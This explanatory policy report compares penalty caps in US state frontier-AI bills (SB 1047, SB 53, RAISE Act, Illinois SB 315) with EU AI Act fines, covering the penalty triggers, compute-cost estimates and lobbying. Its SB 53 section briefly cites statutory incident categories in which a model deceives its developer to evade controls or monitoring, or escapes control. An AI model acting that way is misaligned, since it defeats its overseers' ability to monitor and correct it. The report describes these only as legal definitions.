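# Civil penalties in frontier AI bills compared with developers' revenues and EU fines

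## What a civil penalty is, and the laws compared here

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and only a handful of companies can afford the computing power to train them. Since 2024, three US state legislatures have passed bills that put safety and disclosure duties on those companies. The governor of California vetoed the first, SB 1047 ("SB" stands for Senate Bill). California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 later became law. Each bill lets the state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, ask a court for a civil penalty when a developer breaks the rules. The European Union's AI Act, which applies to many of the same companies, also provides for fines.

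The penalties differ widely in size. SB 1047 tied its penalty to the cost of training the model. The state laws that followed allow penalties of one million dollars, or at most three million, per violation, while the European fine grows with a company's worldwide sales. Judging whether these amounts are large enough first requires knowing what kind of payment each one is and which companies can owe it.

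### Penalties, damages, fines and injunctions

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a company to pay the state for breaking a law. It involves no criminal conviction or prison sentence. Thomson Reuters' *Penal action*, a legal glossary entry that takes its wording from Black's Law Dictionary, describes a case in which the state "sues to recover a penalty from a defendant who has violated a statute".

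A civil penalty is meant to punish and deter. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered penalties for fraud that the SEC, the federal securities regulator, wanted to collect. The Court distinguished money remedies that punish or deter a wrongdoer from those that only restore the earlier state of affairs. It put the SEC's civil penalties in the first group because the securities statutes base the size of the penalty on factors such as blame and repeat offending, and because the SEC does not have to pass the money on to victims.

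Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the attorney general could have sued for a civil penalty and, in the same action, for damages, punitive damages, an injunction and legal fees. Damages compensate for a loss, so their size depends on the harm, whereas a statute can allow a civil penalty even when nobody has lost anything. Punitive damages are added to ordinary damages when the conduct was especially bad. An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop doing it, and an order to withdraw a model could easily cost an AI developer more than any penalty. The list does not include a criminal fine, since that would require a prosecution and a conviction on proof beyond reasonable doubt.

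Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, and the same is true under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois acts also rule out any private right of action, so members of the public cannot sue a developer for breaching them. Someone injured by an AI model has to rely on other laws, which all three acts leave intact. SB 53 does let one group of individuals sue, employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger, and the court can award them legal fees if they win.

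The penalty money goes to the state. SB 1047 would have sent it to California's Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund, and the Illinois act sends it to a fund named for the attorney general. The penalty sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not specify a fund.

Two arrangements differ from the usual one, in which an attorney general sues in court. New York and Illinois each require the largest developers to file a disclosure statement with a state agency. After a hearing, the agency itself can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the AI Act's article on fines for providers of general-purpose models, the Commission (the EU's executive body) sends the company its preliminary findings, hears its reply and then sets the fine. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase it. The European penalty is technically an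 administrative fine, but it serves the same purpose as a civil penalty and can be compared in the same way.

### The five laws and where they stand

California's legislature passed SB 1047 on 29 August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol, to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Its penalties never took effect, but this report includes them for comparison because the later laws set lower ones.

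Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto. Its penalty section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). SB 53 leaves the choice of safety measures largely to the developer and concentrates on disclosure. Its central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. The largest developers must publish a framework and follow it. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or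 serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after negotiating changes that the legislature had yet to pass. She signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. It also cut the penalties, so summaries of RAISE written before the amendment give the older, higher ones. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

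Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 according to the Legal Examiner, or on 7 July according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins. The act copies most of the California and New York model and adds one large duty that no earlier US law had imposed, a yearly audit by an independent third party. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement and the duty to publish a framework start in 2028.

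The EU AI Act of June 2024 is much broader than any of these. It governs many kinds of AI products, and one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The fine under Article 101 applies to the providers of those models.

As of early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three enacted state laws in force. All three face some risk from the federal government. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also describes White House recommendations from March 2026 that Congress override those laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

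### Which companies the laws cover

All four state bills cover models whose training used more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations. Under SB 1047's definition, a large computing cluster can perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of the minimum size running at full theoretical speed would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their theoretical speed and would take longer. The three enacted laws also count operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adapt an existing model).

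The bills differ on the second test. Under SB 1047, the computing power used to train the model had to be worth more than $100 million at cloud market prices. The bill also applied to a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. The developer's income didn't matter, so a start-up with no sales but enough investment to meet the cost test would have been in scope. SB 1047 also set penalties for auditors and operators of computing clusters, with much lower maximums. New York's original act used a $100 million compute-cost test too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

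The enacted laws use the company's revenue instead. A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A research lab with no sales of its own can therefore count as large if its parent company's revenue is high enough. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large in January 2027.

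This threshold determines who can owe the main penalty, because the million-dollar penalty in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But a company that uses investors' money to train a model above 10^26 operations can break these rules without owing that penalty if its revenue is below the threshold.

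In practice, these laws cover few developers. The Legal Examiner names Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies that the Illinois act covers. The New York act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so being based in California does not exempt a developer with users in New York. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois act to cover nearly every developer that the California or New York law covers. From 2028, the attorneys general of all three states could each sue a large developer for the same failure to publish a framework.

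CSIS concluded that the EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current state law. The AI Act has no revenue threshold for these fines. CSIS also found that EU compute thresholds are lower than the American ones and that the Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

### The headline maximums

In the table, training compute cost is the market price of the computing power used to train a model, and worldwide turnover is a company's total annual sales in all countries.

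| Law | Status, December 2026 | Who can owe it | Headline maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost | 10% of training compute cost for a first violation, 30% for a later one |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended) | In force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
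| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Enacted June 2024 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These amounts are maximums. A court or regulator can impose far less, because the three enacted state laws make the penalty depend on the severity of the violation, and the Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement. The amount a developer should expect to pay is lower still, because some violations are never discovered and some cases fail. This amount is usually called the expected penalty, and it equals the likely penalty multiplied by the probability of being caught and made to pay.

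### Four questions to ask of any penalty

The last column of the table is incomplete, even as a guide to the maximum penalty. To understand any penalty, a reader needs to know what triggers it, what the cap is, how violations are counted, and what else the court can order.

The trigger is the act or outcome that must occur before anyone can seek the penalty. Under SB 53, a large developer that never publishes a framework can be penalized even if its models hurt nobody. The percentage penalty in SB 1047 required a violation that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. That penalty, though larger than SB 53's, would not ordinarily have applied to a missing document. The European fine requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

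The cap is the largest penalty the law allows for one violation. When the cap is a percentage instead of a dollar amount, the reader also needs to know what it is a percentage of. Ten percent of the cost of training one model may be more or less than three percent of a company's annual revenue, depending on the company.

The total penalty can depend more on how violations are counted than on the cap for each one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2037* describes a federal rule for banks under which a failure to follow compliance procedures is a separate violation for each day it lasts and at each branch where it happens. A bank that ignored the procedures at ten branches for thirty days would have committed 300 violations. SB 53 sets its cap "per violation" but has no such rule, so it is unclear from the text alone whether leaving a framework unpublished for a year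 is one violation or hundreds.

SB 1047 listed what a court could order besides penalties, ending with any other relief the court thought appropriate. The penalty section of SB 53 provides only for a penalty. But the act preserves every remedy available under existing law, and an attorney general who thinks a million dollars is too little can bring claims under those laws in the same lawsuit.

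## SB 1047: a penalty set as a share of training cost

Section 22606 of the final version of SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for any later one. The court would have calculated that cost by multiplying the amount of computing power used by the average market price of cloud computing (the rate at which data-center owners rent out their chips) at the time of training, regardless of what the developer actually paid.

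The section gave a court no list of factors for choosing an amount below the cap, and nothing in it indicates what a typical penalty would have been. It did list four considerations for a different question, which was whether the developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
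- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risk of critical harm

Several of the bill's main duties required only reasonable care. Even after a disaster, a developer with a good protocol could therefore have argued that it had not violated them and owed no penalty.

### What had to happen first

The percentage penalty covered violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, property harm or theft, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

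This trigger was much easier to meet than the bill's definition of critical harm, which in most cases required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. One injured person or one damaged building would have been enough. Causation would have been harder to prove, because the harm had to result from the violation. If a developer failed to publish its safety protocol and its model later helped someone commit a crime, the attorney general would have had to show that the missing document led to the crime. A developer that skipped the required security measures and had its model stolen would have been easier to penalize, if the court treated the model as property.

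The last part of the trigger required no harm. But the bill didn't define "imminent", so a court would have had to decide how close a danger must be.

### How the clause narrowed during 2024

The bill's first versions were much broader. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed the text of 20 March 2024, which already had the 10% and 30% rates but applied them to the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labor. In that version, the harm condition applied to other remedies, such as deleting the model, but not to the penalty.

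By 3 July the penalty was based on the market price of the training compute. The July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) still allowed the penalty for any violation from 2026 onward. That version also required developers to publish a uniform price schedule for access to the model, and a developer that failed to do so could in theory have owed 10% of its training compute cost. Orders to shut down or delete a model, by contrast, were possible only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

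Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to legislators that month and offered to support the bill if they amended it. It objected to enforcement before any harm had happened, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, and wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. It also proposed that courts consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when judging whether the company had taken reasonable care.

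The August amendments largely did this by applying the harm condition to the civil penalty and no longer to injunctions. The attorney general could therefore still have sued over a violation that had harmed nobody, and could have won an injunction but not a percentage penalty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this.

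Other changes from the July version affected developers' exposure. Under the final text, developers had to submit a signed statement to the attorney general instead of certifying their compliance under penalty of perjury. The final text also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take reasonable care, and it added a $10 million cost threshold for companies that fine-tuned someone else's model.

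### The arguments over the clause

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) opposed the spring version and called its penalties "excessively harsh". Besides the percentages, it objected that developers would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model was safe, which required a certainty it considered impracticable if not impossible to obtain. It also objected that a court could order a developer to delete a model. The final bill met much of this objection by dropping the perjury clause and no longer mentioning deletion by name, but the 10% and 30% rates stayed the same throughout.

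Supporters mostly defended the bill's duties and said less about the size of the penalty. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, stressed how few companies it would affect. According to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, he told a committee that the bill dealt only with models costing at least $100 million to train, and that no such models existed yet as far as anyone knew. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments resembled procedures that the developers already claimed to follow. The analysis opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

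The committee's analysis quoted a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. That argument counts against the later amendment, because the final clause allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat of it. Anthropic would presumably reply that the prospect of a large penalty after a disaster already gives a developer reason to take precautions. That holds only if the developer expects to be found responsible and still has the money to pay.

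### Other remedies and other defendants

Injunctions, damages, punitive damages and legal fees did not depend on the harm trigger, although damages normally require a loss. The bill also set penalties for operators of computing clusters, who had to identify customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down those customers' computing. An operator that broke these rules faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, up to a total of $10 million for related violations. The July version had no separate amounts for operators and appears to have exposed them to the same percentages as developers.

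The final bill applied the same provision to auditors, in most cases only if they had broken the rules intentionally or recklessly. The $50,000 cap refers by number to the section on computing clusters, so it is not entirely clear what an auditor would have owed for a first violation. The bill punished retaliation against employees who reported a danger with the penalty in the state's Labor Code.

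The bill capped total penalties for cluster operators but not for developers. Penalties of 10% for one violation and 30% for each of three more would have added up to the full training compute cost.

Without a rule on corporate structure, a company could train its model in a subsidiary that owned almost nothing, and the subsidiary could go bankrupt when the penalty came. To protect the state's ability to collect, section 22606 would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably designed their structure to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure would impede the recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief. The affiliates would then have been jointly and severally liable, so the state could have collected the whole sum from any of them. The section would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's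 liability onto its customers.

### Working out the caps

The maximum for one violation is a single multiplication:

maximum penalty = 10% or 30% × chip-hours used in training × average rental price of a chip-hour

Because of the bill's $100 million cost threshold, the caps for a newly trained model started just above $10 million and $30 million. New York's original RAISE Act later used those two amounts as fixed caps. The threshold would have risen with inflation from 2026, raising the lowest possible caps too.

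Fine-tuned models had a lower threshold, so their caps could have started just above $1 million and $3 million if a court had counted only the fine-tuning. But the clause referred to the computing power "used to train the covered model", so a court might also have included the original developer's training run, which would have made the caps many times larger.

The bill's other threshold, 10^26 operations, can be converted into dollars with a formula from Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The formula divides the number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplies the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rental price. Denain and Wu assume a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second that achieves 15% to 35% of that speed during the main phase of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00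 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations take 80 million to 187 million chip-hours and cost $120 million to $560 million. Denain and Wu chose the ranges for Chinese companies using chips with weaker memory and networking, so the upper end is probably too high for an American developer. Even the lowest estimate exceeds the bill's $100 million threshold.

No model had reached 10^26 operations when the legislature voted. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power and cost of AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first in its dataset to reach that level. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Some well-known models from early 2025 would not have been covered by the bill. Anthropic told a writer quoted by software developer Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was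 not a 10^26 model.

Grok 4, xAI's next model, has the most detailed cost estimate of any model that would clearly have qualified. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and assumes a rental price of about $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. That comes to $490 million, which gives caps of $49 million and $147 million. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it largely from vague public statements by xAI.

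Models from late 2026 have probably cost more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that training costs at cloud prices had grown by a factor of 2.6 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.2. If that trend continued, a leading model trained a year after Grok 4 would cost between $1.0 billion and $1.6 billion. This range extrapolates from older data and does not describe any particular model.

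Company accounts suggest how much higher the figure could go. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter. Most of this spending cannot have gone into one training run, since it also covers research and serving customers. If a company put $10 billion of computing power into a single model, the caps would be $1 billion and $3 billion.

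| Case | Training compute cost | Cap, first violation | Cap, later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model at the threshold | $10 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| New model at the threshold | $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| 10^26 operations, on Denain and Wu's assumptions | $120–560 million | $12–56 million | $36–168 million |
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | $490 million | $49 million | $147 million |
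| Leading model a year later, if the trend held | $1.0–1.6 billion | $103–157 million | $309–470 million |

### Training compute cost as a base

Training compute cost has advantages as a base for a penalty. It generally rises with the size of the model, so the cap grows without new legislation, and it works even for a company with no sales. It also relies very little on the company's accounts. The original base, development cost excluding labor, would have led to arguments about how to depreciate chips and which research expenses belonged to which model. When compute is valued at market prices, the state needs only the number of chip-hours and a rental rate it can check independently. The developer would have had to estimate nearly the same sum anyway to find out whether the bill covered its model.

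But the number of chip-hours is open to dispute, because a company also runs experiments, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases before the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. They put the share at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers. If all of OpenAI's $5 billion had counted toward one model, the caps would have been $500 million and $1.5 billion. If only final runs had counted, the caps for any single model would have been below $50 million and $150 million, because the final runs cost about $500 million together and produced more than one model. The bill's wording favors this narrower reading, because an experiment that informs a model's design does not train that model. Runs that the developer abandoned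 and restarted, or whose output became training data for the released model, are harder to classify.

The narrower reading also weakens the link between the cap and what a model can do. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computing power in GPT-5's final training run than in GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more computing overall. On this reading, SB 1047 could have set a lower cap for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. A developer could also have lowered its cap by moving work from the final run to earlier research.

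The price is a second source of dispute. The bill called for average market prices but did not specify which chips, contract lengths or cloud companies to average. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu use, Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would cost $369 million to $738 million, and the cap for a first violation would be $37 million to $74 million. Market prices may also differ from what developers pay. The 2024 study found that cloud prices gave costs about twice as high, on average, as a method based on hardware depreciation, because most leading developers own their chips or rent them under private agreements. For Grok 4, however, both methods gave $490 million.

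A more basic weakness is that training gets cheaper. If better chips and methods halved the cost of training a model with a given set of dangerous abilities, the cap for that model would halve too, while the damage it could do would stay the same. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That figure appears to describe the cost of using models, not training them, so SB 1047's caps may not have shrunk at that rate, but training methods have also been improving.

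A model that cost less than $100 million to train would have fallen outside the bill, and its developer would have faced no percentage penalty, whatever the model could do. The Assembly committee saw this problem in June 2024. A state agency could have adjusted the computing-power threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the cost threshold. Under Denain and Wu's most efficient assumption, training a model with 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million once chips rented for less than about $1.25 an hour.

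## SB 53 and the RAISE Act: fixed caps and how they were cut

The laws that followed SB 1047 cap penalties at fixed dollar amounts. A fixed cap requires no estimate of chip-hours or rental prices, but it does not rise with training costs or developers' revenues. In both California and New York, the maximum penalty fell to a tenth of its earlier level before the law took its final form.

### What SB 53 penalizes

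SB 53's penalty clause, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces, is two sentences long. A large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish, or send to the state, a document that the act requires
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

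The civil penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation, which the penalty clause does not define, and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring the case.

*SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, describes the duties behind these violations. The required documents include the framework, a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that the company uses internally. The developer sends these summaries confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Because the clause refers to a "compliant" document, a developer that publishes a framework that omits a required topic could also owe a penalty.

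The ban on misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether the developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
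- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

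The act lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but sets no standard for any of them, so whether a developer has broken its framework depends on what it chose to write. A company violates the act if it promises to run a particular test before every release and then skips it, but a promise only to consider suitable testing is hard to break. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the attorney general would have a weaker case against a company that relaxed its framework before doing something the old version prohibited.

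### How California arrived at $1 million

SB 53 began in 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July its author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced that he was turning it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, in a press release titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The text of 8 July contained a penalty clause with two amounts left blank, one for ordinary violations and another for willful or reckless ones.

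Wiener then agreed with the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on amounts to fill the blanks in SB 53. The committee's earlier analysis, for a hearing on 16 July and also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the amendments. They sorted violations into tiers by whether the developer acted knowingly and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The amendments of 5 September replaced all of these tiers with a single cap.

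| Violation | Cap in July 2025 | Cap since 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, no material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, material risk, later | $10 million | $1 million |

The floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025) describes this change as a reduction of the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is accurate only for a company that knowingly endangers people more than once. The cap stayed the same for a first violation of that kind and rose by a factor of ten or a hundred for all less serious violations. The September text also removed a right to cure. Under the July text, a developer that missed a publication deadline for the first time would have owed nothing if it published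 the document within 30 days of the attorney general's notice.

Under the enacted text, a court would presumably set the penalty for a late report far below $1 million, because the amount has to reflect severity. But the July text guaranteed a small penalty for a small lapse, and the enacted text leaves the amount to the judge.

Other amendments made the same day narrowed which violations could be penalized and which developers could be fined. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. The July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. Under the final text, a developer that does not report stolen weights breaks the reporting rule only if the theft results in death, injury or a catastrophe.

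The amendments also removed yearly independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. The auditors would have checked whether the company was following its safety protocol and listed any passages too unclear to check. Without those reports, the attorney general has one less way to learn that a company has violated its framework, or that the framework is too vague to violate.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so enforcement also depends on that office's staff. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported in August that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight positions and about $2 million a year, and could not cover the cost from its existing budget. That is twice the present cap for one violation. The estimate also covered receiving and reviewing incident reports, a job later given to the Office of Emergency Services. After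 that change, the floor analysis put the cost of any new enforcement staff in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars at a minimum.

### Who asked for the cut

The public record shows who took part in the talks but not who proposed $1 million. Wiener told the committee at the September hearing that he had worked on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration" (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, similarly described the final changes as the result of negotiations with the governor's administration and others, meant to address good-faith concerns about large developers.

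Wiener's communications director gave the San Francisco Public Press a longer list of participants, including technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits and why, Wiener could not recall many of the details, and a spokesperson said the office could not answer.

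San Francisco Public Press then requested legislative records. It reported in a December follow-up that it had received an archive of letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The Senate Rules Committee cited a legal exemption that allows it to withhold those communications.

According to the privacy committee's September analysis, the bill's authors narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", and the penalty cut is among the examples listed. Yet the published objections do not match the change very well. In a joint letter about the amended bill, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) called its penalties steep and disproportionate for technical errors. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation, and enforcement only against material failures. The September amendments removed the 30 days the bill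 had offered and raised the cap for technical errors. The penalty cut did help a company worried about a $10 million penalty for knowingly creating a danger a second time, but that concern does not appear in the quoted parts of the letter.

Governor Newsom's position is also hard to establish. In his 2024 veto message on SB 1047, he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". His administration took part in the negotiations that lowered the maximum penalty a year later, but nothing in the record shows whether it asked for the reduction.

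### New York: from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had much higher caps, at $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for a repeat. It set a separate penalty of $10,000 for violating its whistleblower rules.

The two main amounts, $10 million and $30 million, equal the lowest caps SB 1047 would have set for a newly trained model (10% and 30% of $100 million). The drafters may have deliberately converted the percentages into dollars, but neither the California committee's comparison of the bills nor the press reports on the negotiations explain the match.

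The RAISE Act was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision when California cut its cap. Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). If the copy included SB 53's penalty clause, her proposal had a flat $1 million cap, with no increase for repeat violations. The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, rejected so large a change, and the talks appeared to stall for a time.

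They settled in December on SB 53's text with additions. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reported agreed caps of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and both are now in the General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*). Each is a tenth of what the legislature had passed. SB 53 has no higher cap for repeat violations, so the sponsors presumably won that in the talks, although Route Fifty does not list it among their gains.

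Section 1427 penalizes the same four kinds of violation as SB 53, and the amount again depends on severity. Some of the other provisions the sponsors won make those violations easier to commit or prove. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must also report if it reasonably believes one has happened. Its framework must explain how it will "handle" risks, where California's law says "approach". It must also describe its measures in detail, which gives the attorney general more commitments to check.

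The sponsors lost on two larger points. They wanted the law to cover companies based on training compute cost instead of revenue, so that it would reach well-funded companies with few sales and Chinese developers with lower revenues. They also wanted to forbid the release of unsafe models. The San Francisco Public Press concluded in December that the sponsors had kept the bill's stronger accountability and liability provisions, but the penalties are stronger only in comparison with California's.

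The $1,000-a-day penalty for a missing disclosure statement is separate from section 1427. A developer that went a full year without the required statement would owe $365,000. The penalty would reach $1 million after 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months.

Lobbying over the bill is better documented in New York than in California. Axios reported that technology and AI lobbyists negotiated changes to bring the New York bill closer to SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the organizations pressing Hochul for this included OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Both reports describe a campaign to align the whole bill with California's law, and neither mentions a separate demand about the penalty amount, which fell as part of that alignment.

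In July 2026, Illinois adopted New York's caps of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. It also adopted the independent audits that California had removed from SB 53. California is now the only one of the three states without a higher cap for repeat violations.

### The case for lower caps, and the replies

The main justification for smaller penalties is that the newer laws demand less. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiener described SB 53 as a law about transparency, not liability, in contrast to SB 1047. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* draws the same distinction and calls the act preventive rather than punitive. A company that publishes a report two weeks late has done much less wrong than one that releases a model it should have known was dangerous, so on this view its penalty should be much smaller.

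The argument is weaker for concealment than for late paperwork. A developer that hid test results showing that its model gives expert help with a biological weapon would also be committing a disclosure violation. The July version of SB 53 accounted for this by reserving its highest caps for knowing violations that put people at risk. The enacted version sets the same cap for hiding such results as for forgetting to publish a routine update.

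Supporters also argued that the duties are cheap to meet. Anthropic wrote to legislators that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. If that is right, even a modest penalty could cost more than compliance. But Anthropic also warned in the letter that, without the law, competition could increasingly push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. If it does, developers will also be more tempted to break the law, and a penalty that was large enough in 2025 may become too small.

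The trade groups considered even $1 million too much. Their joint letter objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", which they thought would punish honest mistakes without deterring real harm. This objection treats the maximum fine as the usual one, but the groups had some reason to worry because the clause doesn't tell courts how much to fine a developer for a minor error. They also objected that a developer may not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The act partly addresses this by letting a developer file an amended report when it learns more.

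Lobbyists in New York argued that companies would have more certainty if state laws matched, and Hochul praised the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, although the final caps differed. Uniform duties do save money, since a developer can write one framework and follow one set of reporting rules. It is harder to see why the penalties have to match. A company that complies pays no penalty in either state, and its compliance work is the same whether the cap is $1 million or $10 million. Uniformity also gives no reason to prefer the lower amount, except that California had enacted its law first.

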